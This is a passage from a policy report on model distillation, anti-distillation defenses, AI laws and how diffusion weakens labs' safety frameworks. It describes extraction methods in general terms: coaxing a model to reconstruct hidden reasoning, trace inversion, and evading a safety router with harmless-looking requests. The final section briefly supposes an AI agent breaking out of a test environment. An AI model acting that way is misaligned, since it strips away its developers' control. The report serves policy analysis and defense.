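Banning accounts has a limited effect. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the collectors' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI says that the companies switch automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. Some of those routes run through services that hide who sent a request.

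Labs can see more of a distillation campaign if they share information. In April, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies had begun sharing information about distillation attempts through the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum had already set up a general exchange of information about model weaknesses, which its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as open only to member companies. According to MeriTalk, the agencies want sharing to include cloud platforms and services that resell access to many models.

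Detection has worked at least once, when Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign in progress. But the alleged Alibaba campaign began two months after Anthropic announced stronger defenses, and it was larger than the three earlier ones combined. By the time Anthropic counted the exchanges, the collectors already had the answers.

These measures also burden honest users. The Frontier Model Forum notes that every collection method it describes also has harmless uses. If a lab with 10 million honest accounts wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would flag 10,000 honest accounts while looking for perhaps 25,000 fraudulent ones. If labs share their suspicions, one lab's mistake could lock a customer out of all of them. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks for students, security researchers and startups, because fraudsters most often exploited the programs for those groups.

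### Withholding reasoning traces

A lab can hide its model's reasoning traces, which are especially useful for training other models. Because the traces are hidden from everyone, the lab doesn't have to identify who is collecting outputs for training. This is easy to do, but it makes the model's work harder to check, and other models can still learn a lot from the summaries that labs show instead.

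Followers can also try to recover the reasoning that a lab hides. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The Frontier Model Forum describes collectors who have the model correct a draft of some reasoning, or grade an answer and explain its criteria in detail. Allouah and colleagues cite another method, trace inversion, which trains a separate model to reconstruct detailed reasoning from the summaries and answers that the lab shows. The reconstruction only has to contain steps worth learning, even if they differ from the original.

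### Altering answers so that they teach less

A lab can also change the answers themselves. Antidistillation sampling (ADS), which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025, alters the probabilities from which the teacher model draws each token. Allouah and colleagues show that ADS approximates a general rule for the defender:

released probability ∝ original probability × exp(−λv)

Here *v* is the value of an output for training a student, and λ sets the strength of the defense. At λ = 0 the teacher samples as usual, and as λ rises it becomes less likely to produce the outputs that would teach a student the most. The lab doesn't know which model the follower is training, so it estimates *v* with a small model of its own, called a proxy student. ADS estimates how each possible token would change the proxy's training, which takes a lot of computing.

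Allouah and colleagues propose a cheaper defense called Product-of-Experts (PoE). It treats an output as valuable when the teacher gives it a much higher probability, *p*, than the proxy student does, *q*. With *v* = ln *p* − ln *q*, the rule becomes

released probability ∝ p^(1−γ) · q^γ

where γ lies between 0 and 1 and plays the role of λ. In the earlier example, the teacher gave "cup", "mug" and "glass" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gave them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the proxy agrees with the student and γ is 0.65, the teacher draws its next word with probabilities of about 0.57, 0.27 and 0.16. "Cup" is still the most likely word, but the KL divergence between what the teacher writes and what the student already expects falls from 0.085 to about 0.012, so the student has less to learn.

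The researchers tested both defenses on a teacher model with 7 billion parameters and a student model with 3 billion. An ordinary student weighted all the teacher's answers equally, while a selective student gave more weight to the answers that helped it most. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) and MATH (competition mathematics) problems each model solved, and how long the teacher took to write its answers.

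| Test | Defense | Teacher (%) | Ordinary student (%) | Selective student (%) | Writing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | None | 87 | 57 | 57 | 1.0× |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82 | 34 | 52 | 2.9× |
| GSM8K | PoE | 82 | 39 | 49 | 1.6× |
| MATH | None | 62 | 15 | 15 | 1.0× |
| MATH | ADS | 61 | 9 | 13 | 3.9× |
| MATH | PoE | 60 | 9 | 13 | 2.3× |

ADS lowers the ordinary student's GSM8K score by 23 points but the selective student's by only about 5, roughly as many as the teacher itself loses. PoE does slightly better on GSM8K, takes much less time, and damages the teacher's reasoning less. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the traces by whether a reader could identify and check each step, and PoE received more high grades than ADS. A human rater who graded 30 of the traces without knowing their source mostly agreed with Claude.

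These results probably overstate how well the defenses work. The selective student only reweighted answers it already had, whereas a real follower could also ask new questions, rewrite the answers or train further. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that further training can defeat such defenses. But the experiments on these two defenses cover only small models and short mathematics problems, so they can't show how well either would protect a long programming job.

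Simpler changes to the answers seem to protect even less. OwnYourAI, a company that sells AI systems, summarizes experiments in which paraphrasing left almost all of an answer's training value intact. On a scale where 1 means no protection, light rephrasing scored 0.990 and a complete rewrite 1.012. Planting errors in some of the answers made student models less fluent in conversation but hardly affected their mathematics or programming, the skills followers want most.

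If a lab alters every answer, all its customers get a slower and slightly less accurate model. The US agencies therefore recommend altering answers only when a lab is highly confident that a request is part of malicious distillation. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, notes that the lab is not supposed to tell the user. Secrecy makes the defense harder to evade but also makes mistakes more harmful. A researcher whose benchmark looks like a collection campaign would publish wrong results without knowing that the answers had been altered, and so could not appeal. Collectors may be better prepared, since according to the agencies' advisory they already test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures.

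### Restricting and delaying release

A follower can't collect a model's answers without access to the model. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public mainly to prevent attacks, but the restriction also blocked ordinary distillation. Anthropic later extended Project Glasswing, the program through which defenders use the model, to about 150 more organizations in over fifteen countries.

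The restriction gave those defenders a head start of about five months before anyone could download GLM-5.3, but it did not stop Z.ai from developing a similar ability to build exploits. The value of the head start depends on how many flaws the defenders fixed and how quickly users installed the fixes. The restriction put everyone outside the program at a disadvantage, including small software projects that had nobody to apply for access.

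Anthropic chose a less restrictive arrangement for Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June with safeguards that route some requests to a weaker model. Users with an honest purpose still get an answer, which is often better than a refusal. Someone collecting answers to train another model gets only the weaker model's text on the same subjects. But the router can act only on requests that look dangerous. Kaunismaa and colleagues passed on hazardous chemistry skills using answers that looked harmless, and a router would probably have let many of their requests through.

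Z.ai's delay worked differently because it came before an irreversible release. Two weeks gave its security partners time to report some serious flaws, but hardly enough time for the owners of most software to fix them and get the fixes to users. The delay also couldn't help with flaws that nobody had found yet. The Firefox versions that Ament and colleagues attacked with GLM-5.3 came out in September and October, after the model's release.

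A longer delay would help more if defenders used the time. It would also hold back researchers and companies that want the model for ordinary work, and a competitor with no such policy could publish first. Neither a restriction nor a delay affects the spread of methods, and a follower can still learn related skills from models that are already public.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of open weights

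After publishing a model's weights, a developer can protect the public only through limits on what the model knows or can do. The Next Web describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. A company that hosts an open model can put such a filter in front of it, but an attacker who runs the model privately will leave the filter out.

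Filtering dangerous material out of the pretraining data is harder to undo than trying to remove the knowledge after training. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtering took less than 1% of the training compute and did not noticeably harm the models' other abilities. The models resisted relearning the material through up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. Methods applied after training usually fail much sooner.

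Shang and colleagues passed this gap in knowledge on to another model through distillation, so a developer with a finished model might get part of the benefit without pretraining a new one.

Filtering has two limits. The Deep Ignorance models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, for example from a web search. And 300 million tokens is a small amount for a large company, whose fine-tuning datasets may contain billions. Filtering is therefore much better at stopping an individual or a small group than a well-funded developer that wants to restore the knowledge.

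It is also unclear how well filtering works for hacking. A model that has never read about pathogens can't easily deduce the details, but a model that programs well already has much of what it needs to exploit software, and post-training can supply the rest, as it did for GLM-5.3. The most prominent attempt to filter out hacking data is Moonshot's, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Filtering in either field also hurts legitimate users, since a vaccine researcher or a security tester may need exactly the knowledge the developer left out.

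### Training compute in New York, California and the EU

New York legislators at first tried to cover distillation directly. According to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026), the original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to models trained from those through "knowledge distillation" if the computing for the distillation cost over $5 million.

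The law that takes effect on January 1, 2027 no longer has this clause. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Hochul signed the original act on December 19, 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals the earlier text and defines a frontier model by computing alone, with the threshold still at 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but not the computing used to train a teacher model. A student model could therefore come close to a covered model's abilities and remain outside the law.

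The old clause would have missed many student models too. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on training R1 from its base model, far below the clause's $5 million threshold. The clause also defined distillation as supervised learning that trains a smaller model. A follower could have argued that this didn't cover reinforcement learning with a frontier model as grader, or a student as large as its teacher. The state would also have had to prove where the training data came from, something even the federal agencies have not done publicly.

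A threshold based on computing leaves out developers that catch up using less of it. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, or 4% of New York's threshold of 10²⁶. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about a tenth as much in two years. The law will then cover the first developers to reach that capability but not necessarily later ones.

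The act's strictest duties apply to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the amendment replaced a test based on computing with this revenue test. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about their models, report serious incidents, and avoid false statements about risk. The main penalties, up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, apply only to large developers.

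The act does not exempt foreign companies. It covers frontier models developed, deployed or operated even partly in New York, and it counts making a model available for others to copy and modify as deployment. A Chinese company that published a large enough model could therefore have duties under the act. Collecting a penalty would be hard if the company had no staff or assets in the United States. New York also can't easily hold the American companies that run the downloaded model responsible. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that a company that only hosts another developer's model, or builds products on it, is not a frontier developer.

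Under one provision, a developer may ignore the risk from information that the public can already get in similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". A frontier lab therefore can't leave a danger out of its assessment just because an open-weight model already gives the same answers.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same computing threshold and also counts later fine-tuning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes the two laws' scope as largely identical. Neither law's definition mentions synthetic data.

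The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The act's recitals count the operations used to generate synthetic data toward that total. The act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

Counting the computing used to generate synthetic data toward a student model's training total makes little difference. A model performs roughly two operations per active parameter to write a token. If a teacher uses 100 billion parameters at a time, writing 720 billion tokens, the upper estimate for Alibaba's alleged collection, takes about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, or 1.4% of the EU threshold. The text is valuable because of the computing that went into training the teacher, which still isn't counted in the student's total. R1 would also fall below the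 EU threshold.

### Federal measures against distillation

The White House memo of April 23 mainly offered help to American labs. Axios reports that the administration planned to tell the labs what it learned about foreign distillation campaigns and to help the private sector develop defenses. The memo set no safety requirements for models produced by distillation.

Eight days earlier, members of Congress had introduced the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which includes penalties. According to FDD Action (2026), a group that endorses the bill, the Secretary of State would identify foreign entities that extract capabilities from closed American models and list them publicly. The government could then impose sanctions that freeze their assets, or add them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts what American companies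 may sell them.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the AI model theft bill, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026). The bill had not become law by mid-November, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged the government to pass it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

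Hansen argues that the bill would give the United States time to develop its own models safely. The threat of sanctions might deter a company that depends on foreign customers, banks or chips. But the Commerce Department put Z.ai, then better known as Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, and the company went on to build GLM-5.3. The listing may have slowed Z.ai down, but it did not prevent the company from coming close to the frontier.

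A narrower proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act, appeared in October. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write voluntary standards for preventing distillation by entities from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among developers of open models. Representative Pat Harrigan, one of the bill's two sponsors, believes that China deliberately stays six to twelve months behind and copies American work for 5% to 10% of the cost. Representative George Whitesides, the other sponsor, sees each month of delay as time to build safeguards.

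A proposed federal safety law could reach followers more directly. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated July 22, concerns frontier models made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce. Under the bill, a model's risk is acceptable if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The table compares the rules as they would apply to a Chinese follower.

| Rule | Status | Does it reach a developer abroad? | Does it reach a model below the computing threshold? | Does it require safeguards? |
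|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | Yes, if the model is in use in New York | No | Large developers must publish and follow a framework |
| SB 53 | In force | Similar to New York | No | Similar to New York |
| EU AI Act | In force | Yes, if the model is on the EU market | Only with lighter duties | Yes, for models with systemic risk |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Pending | Yes | Yes | No |
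| AI Cyber Defense Act | Pending | No, it guides American companies | Not applicable | No |

The bill on model theft covers small and foreign developers, but it punishes them for how they obtained their data and does not make their models safer. A company that trained on the same text from a public dataset, or developed the same capability by itself, could publish an equally dangerous model without risking being put on the list. The safety laws do address the danger, but a developer that follows the frontier labs can stay below the laws' thresholds or operate where they are hard to enforce. American law is therefore weakest against a model like R1, which came from abroad, took little computing power to train and is free to download.

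### Research, competition and defense

Critics of the model theft bill mostly accept its aim. The Center for Data Innovation thinks existing computer fraud and trade secret laws are probably inadequate against extraction at this scale, but wants the bill changed so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research.

何 (2026), in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* ("US bill against AI model theft raises concerns that it may hinder innovation"), sets out the objections in more detail. The bill relies heavily on violations of terms of service, which are private contracts that differ between companies and can change at any time. A lab could therefore in effect change what counts as a federal offense by editing its terms. Critics want to limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also worry that the government could put a company on the public list based largely on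 claims by competing labs. They want a public summary of the evidence in each case and explicit protection for open-source development and safety research.

These are reasonable changes, and the restriction to fraud matters most. Many open projects, such as Olmo 3, train on the outputs of closed models. A rule that treated every breach of terms as theft would threaten these projects more than the large campaigns, because the projects publish what they did and can't hide behind thousands of false accounts. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce objects more broadly that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint about false accounts.

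The effect on competition is a harder problem. Frontier labs forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and effective defenses would make that ban much stronger. Customers could end up with fewer cheap models to choose from, and developers such as Thinking Machines, which used Kimi K2.5 in training, could have fewer good models to train from. If the main worry is misuse, a lab could reduce this harm by licensing its outputs to developers that agree to keep comparable safeguards, though it may not want to help a competitor.

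Open weights also help defenders. For example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models refused. The Next Web mentions Antares, open-weight models from Cisco that search code for security flaws. A hospital or bank can run such a model on its own machines without sharing private code. Papadatos thinks the benefit to defenders is overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities".

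Developers may be able to partly separate a model's defensive uses from its offensive ones. GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding known flaws but much worse at exploiting them, so the two skills don't always develop together. Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and still released a strong programming model. But this kind of restriction would also hinder defenders, who write exploits to find out which reported flaws an attacker could actually use.

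## What diffusion does to a lab's own safety commitments

The safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow the lab to take weaker precautions if other developers do. As capabilities spread to models with weak safeguards, the labs have more reason to weaken their own, and it becomes less clear how much one lab's precautions protect the public.

### What the labs promise

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic promises to maintain protections on any model that could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. The protections include classifiers, access controls and rewards for reporting jailbreaks. The company also publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three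 to six months, a report on its models' risks.

The recommendations for the industry are stricter. For example, a developer whose models can automate AI research should be able to show that even attackers backed by a leading state could not use or steal those models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI rates a model "High" if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It promises not to release such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It rates a model "Critical" if the model creates a new kind of threat. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development,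 and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified them.

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. On September 1, OpenAI rated its model Astra Critical for hacking, the first model to receive that rating.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "critical capability levels" for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and AI research. When a model reaches one, Google must write a safety case arguing that its safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal body must approve the case before public release. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside assessment, concludes that the April update improved the framework but that it still depends on internal judgment and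 has limited accountability to outsiders.

The labs use fixed baselines to measure how much a model helps with dangerous tasks. OpenAI's baseline for known biological threats is the tools available in 2021, Google's for misuse is a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's for novel weapons is the best AI models of 2023. A new open-weight model therefore doesn't change whether a lab's own model counts as dangerous, but it can change how many safeguards the lab then requires.

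### Anthropic's decision on pausing

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic's old safety policy set out the safeguards needed at each capability level to keep risk acceptable, and that the company had committed to pause if it fell short. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

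Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, it says, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, as saying that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

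Anthropic replaced its general promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. If it has a "highly capable" model (roughly, one that could replace its research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress) and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay further work until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches their precautions. If a single competitor finds a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match that safeguard but won't necessarily delay.

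Diffusion weakens both promises to delay. A poorly safeguarded developer a few months behind could end Anthropic's lead, and its presence would also mean that not all competitors had strong precautions. Anthropic does not define how long a significant lead is or which followers count as competitors. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but outsiders can't easily enforce this statement of intent.

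In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has replaced firm limits with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable, but he gives it credit for changing the policy openly instead of quietly breaking it later.

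Anthropic's reasoning is more convincing about other frontier labs than about followers. OpenAI and Google could continue if Anthropic paused, but a follower that trains on Claude's answers would not get the newer answers it needed unless another lab's were equally good and it could obtain them. On February 23, the day before it published the new policy, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude on a large scale. A pause at Anthropic would slow those developers to the extent that they depend on Claude.

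### What the competitor clauses allow

A competitor clause lets a lab relax its safety commitments if rivals release comparable models without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI's clause is the most explicit. The company must first rigorously confirm that another frontier developer has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It may then require less of its own models in that field, as long as this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to show that it does. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it.

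The requirement to stay more protective would prevent two closed labs from copying each other's safeguard cuts exactly, but it sets a very low minimum when the other model has open weights. Users can remove such a model's safeguards, so almost any protection at OpenAI would be stronger. The main remaining limit is that OpenAI must itself judge that the change would not meaningfully raise overall risk.

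OpenAI also considers other developers' models in its ordinary release decisions. Its safety advisers judge whether a release has enough safeguards based partly on "baseline risk from other deployments". The framework does not apply the clause's conditions to that comparison, so a rival model with weaker safeguards could affect a decision without a public announcement.

Google's version has fewer conditions. When Google assesses misuse risk, it may consider whether similarly capable public models have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then be less likely to add much risk. It may also protect a model's weights less strictly if the model is not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. The framework does not require Google to announce such a decision or to remain more protective than the developers of those models.

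Anthropic allows a similar argument but adds a procedure. The procedure applies if Anthropic concludes that the industry as a whole is creating high risk and justifies going ahead partly because others pose the risk anyway. It must then compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how this affected its decision, and describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

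| Lab | When weaker safeguards elsewhere can count | Main conditions | Risks from the model's own behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | When industry-wide risk is high and the lab wants to proceed | Analysis of competitors in the risk report; board and trust approval if the argument is important | Not excluded |
| OpenAI | When a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards | No meaningful rise in overall risk, public announcement, more protection than the rival | Not excluded |
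| Google DeepMind | When judging the risk that people will misuse a released model | None specific to this comparison | Left out of the factors for deployment |

A competitor clause matters least for a new model that no competitor has matched. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, compared with the 54.4% Z.ai reported for GLM-5.3. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards even though GLM-5.3 was already available for download. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests that used jailbreaks, up from 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The clause could have more effect later, when open-weight models reach Astra's level and OpenAI has to decide whether its safeguards are still worth the inconvenience to customers.

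### Distillation as a gap in the frameworks

All three labs plan for the theft of a model's weights, but none of their frameworks treats a rival's training on the model's answers as a way for risk to spread beyond the lab. OpenAI discusses distillation only as a way to make smaller versions of its own models. If the original model was below the High threshold, the smaller version ordinarily needs no additional safety measures. Google's security rules cover the theft and unauthorized modification of weights.

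Anthropic once promised to protect its less capable models against distillation attacks. It removed this promise in October 2024 because those models had not reached harmful capability levels, but wrote that distillation remained a concern for more capable ones. In its July 2026 policy, it mentions distillation only in the record of past changes. It recommends that developers consider harm through the use of their products or through stolen weights, but its recommendations do not cover harm through another company's model trained on the answers of a developer's model.

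Anthropic has publicly warned that distilled models probably lose Claude's safeguards, and The Next Web reports that the company's main stated concern about open-weight models has moved from intellectual property to safety. Anthropic tries to detect and block distillation, but its policy doesn't require it to estimate, before a release, how soon followers could use the new model's answers to train a model without safeguards. This omission is hard to reconcile with its warnings. A lab could add such an estimate to its risk assessment without waiting for a law.

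### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what models already available make possible. If R is the total expected harm from all AI models, then

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(without the release)

A lab can reasonably compare a release with the available alternatives to estimate its marginal risk, which is the risk the release adds. If anyone can download a model that explains how to exploit a certain flaw, a lab that blocks the same explanation prevents little harm and may inconvenience people who want to repair the flaw. But the absolute risk, which is the total with the release included, can be high even when the marginal risk is low.

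The comparison can permit an endless series of releases if followers keep up. Suppose, on a made-up scale, that the best open-weight model has a danger level of 40 and a lab releases a model at 50. A year later, the best open-weight model is at 90 and the lab releases one at 100. A lab that accepts a 10-point increase over what is already available would approve both releases, even though the danger level of its models had doubled. Anthropic partly addresses this problem by promising to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small.

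Through copying, the lab may also have helped create the baseline against which it measures marginal risk. Suppose a well-guarded release directly causes one unit of expected harm. Followers copy it and publish an unguarded model in month 5, which causes half a unit of harm a month. Without the release, they would have published that model in month 14. If the lab looks only at models available on release day, it calculates a marginal risk of 1 unit. But its release also brought the unguarded model forward by nine months, which adds 4.5 units, so the true marginal risk is 5.5 units.

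Anthropic's definition of a marginal risk analysis refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The risks from a follower's model are partly avoidable if a lab's model produced answers that helped train it. To use a marginal risk argument consistently, the lab would have to separate what followers would have achieved anyway from what they achieved because of its earlier releases. The evidence on how much copying contributes is too weak for a precise answer, but it doesn't justify assuming the contribution is zero.

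### Whether one lab's safeguards only buy time

The case that diffusion undermines a single lab's commitments has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Followers reach frontier capabilities within months.
2. Most frontier safeguards do not reach the followers' models.
3. The harm people can do depends on the least safeguarded model that is capable enough.
4. One lab's commitments therefore mainly buy time.

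Measured lags of roughly three to seven months support the claim about speed, at least on average. But followers have been slower to match frontier labs at long cyberattacks than at building exploits, and Moonshot chose to limit its latest model's hacking skills. A frontier lab's safeguards can therefore matter for longer in fields that followers find difficult or choose to avoid.

Wei and Shu (2026) formalize the claim about safeguards in *A Public Theory of Distillation Resistance via Constraint-Coupled Reasoning Architectures*. A student model can come very close to its teacher's capabilities while remaining far from it in properties such as consistent refusals, or, as they put it, "capability is more portable than control". They propose designing models whose performance depends on internal safety constraints, so that copying one without the other would be difficult. The paper includes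 no experiments, so it explains the concern without adding evidence for it.

The official tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are better evidence, at least for hacking. However, a follower that keeps its model closed can run the same kinds of outer safeguards as a frontier lab.

The most doubtful premise is that harm depends on the least safeguarded model. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk", The Next Web reports. A slightly weaker model can be more dangerous if it never refuses, but not everyone will switch to it. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a frontier model and its safeguards stop 90 of them. If 30 of the 90 succeed with an open-weight model, the frontier lab's safeguards still keep 60 people from succeeding.

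How many people switch depends on their skill, money and determination. Someone who wants help with a simple fraud may give up after a few refusals, while an organized group can rent computers and modify a model so that it no longer refuses. The premise is therefore closest to the truth for rare, well-planned attacks in which a single success would be catastrophic. Capable models also don't automatically lead to attacks. The early lack of reported attacks with GLM-5.3 fits this, although victims may need more time to discover and report one.

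Even if all three premises hold, a lab's commitments can do more than buy time. A lab that tests safeguards on real customers learns which ones work and can share the results with other developers and lawmakers. It can also refuse to release a model that followers would have copied. If every lab relaxes its standards because it expects the others to, the labs create the situation they were worried about.

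The premises support common rules better than they support giving up safeguards. Google writes that some of its precautions are much less useful to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that frontier developers signed a joint letter called Pacing the Frontier in August 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI were slowing some releases but not stopping.

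### An illustration of withholding a model

A simple calculation shows when one lab's restraint can delay followers. The figures are made up. A frontier lab finishes a model in month 0. If it releases the model, followers train on the answers and reach the same level five months later. If it doesn't, they get there on their own in month 14. When the lab withholds the model for *w* months, followers arrive at

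A(w) = min(w + 5, 14)

The function "min" selects the smaller number, because followers take whichever route is faster.

| Months withheld | Month in which followers arrive | Delay compared with immediate release | Months from the lab's release to the followers' arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 11 | 6 | 5 |
| 9 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 12 | 14 | 9 | 2 |

Withholding the model for six months delays followers by six months, but withholding it for 12 months delays them by only nine. Followers working alone would finish before they could copy a model released after month 9, so withholding it longer than that only keeps the safeguarded model from the public. If the lab waited more than 14 months, the followers' model would be the first one the public could use.

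Withholding can delay followers by at most 14 − 5 = 9 months, the time that copying saves them. If they could reach the same level alone by month 8 instead of month 14, the longest possible delay would be three months. A lab's restraint therefore achieves more when followers depend more on copying.

Another frontier lab can cancel most of the effect. Suppose a rival releases an equally capable model in month 2. Followers copy that model and arrive in month 7, so the first lab can delay them by only two months, however long it waits. If both labs hold back for six months, followers arrive in month 11. This is the collective action problem that Anthropic describes, except that here only the few developers at the frontier need to agree.

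The benefit of restricting access to a model can be small, judging by Mythos Preview. Within four months, Z.ai came close to matching it at building exploits. If Z.ai did so without access to the model's answers, the restriction delayed it by less than four months in that skill, because copying would also have taken time.

The date when followers would reach a capability on their own can shift. Just an announcement can bring it forward by showing that the capability is possible (the "four minute mile" effect), and so can older models that teach some of the same skills. A lab might gain more time by keeping even the existence of a capability secret, but defenders outside the lab would then not know they had to prepare.

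A lab can also release a model while withholding some of its skills. OpenAI planned to release Astra generally but limit advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first, then extend access to defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Followers could start copying Astra's general abilities immediately but would get few examples of its best hacking. As with the routing around Claude Fable 5, this works only if the safeguards detect requests for the withheld skills.

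### What defenders can do with the time

AISI calls the lag in hacking ability a "preparation time" for defenders who have access to the best closed models. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organizations to invest in basic security and use AI in their defenses.

In 2025 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner used the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between when a dangerous capability first appears and when it becomes widely available. She argued that society should use this period to become more resilient, because trying to stop the spread indefinitely would be unrealistic and require intrusive control. On this view, a lab's commitments can be valuable even if other developers are certain to catch up.

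The value of restraint depends on how fast defenders work. Suppose, again for illustration, that defenders get the model in month 0 and fix half of the remaining serious flaws every four months. They would have fixed 58% by month 5, 85% by month 11 and 91% by month 14. In the withholding example, the first six months of restraint would let them fix another 27% of the flaws before followers arrived, and the next three months only 6% more. The gains would be smaller if new software kept introducing flaws or if users were slow to install the fixes.

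If the lab withholds the model from defenders too, the defenders lose their most useful tool for preparing. Project Glasswing avoided this problem, but only for its members.

A delay of a few months probably gives less protection against biological weapons than against hacking, because new detection systems, vaccines and stockpiles can take years. Some promises in the frameworks would help with these defenses, which remain useful after other developers catch up, no matter whose model an attacker uses. For models that could help create novel weapons, Anthropic promises to develop policy recommendations for early detection and response and share them with policymakers. OpenAI lists contributing to pandemic preparedness among its measures for a model with Critical biological capability.

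### Risks that other developers' models do not excuse

The argument about the least safeguarded model applies to people who want to cause harm and can choose among models, but not to a lab losing control of its own model. If an AI agent breaks out of a test environment, the damage depends on how that model behaves and how well the lab contains it. A poorly guarded open-weight model elsewhere doesn't reduce that damage.

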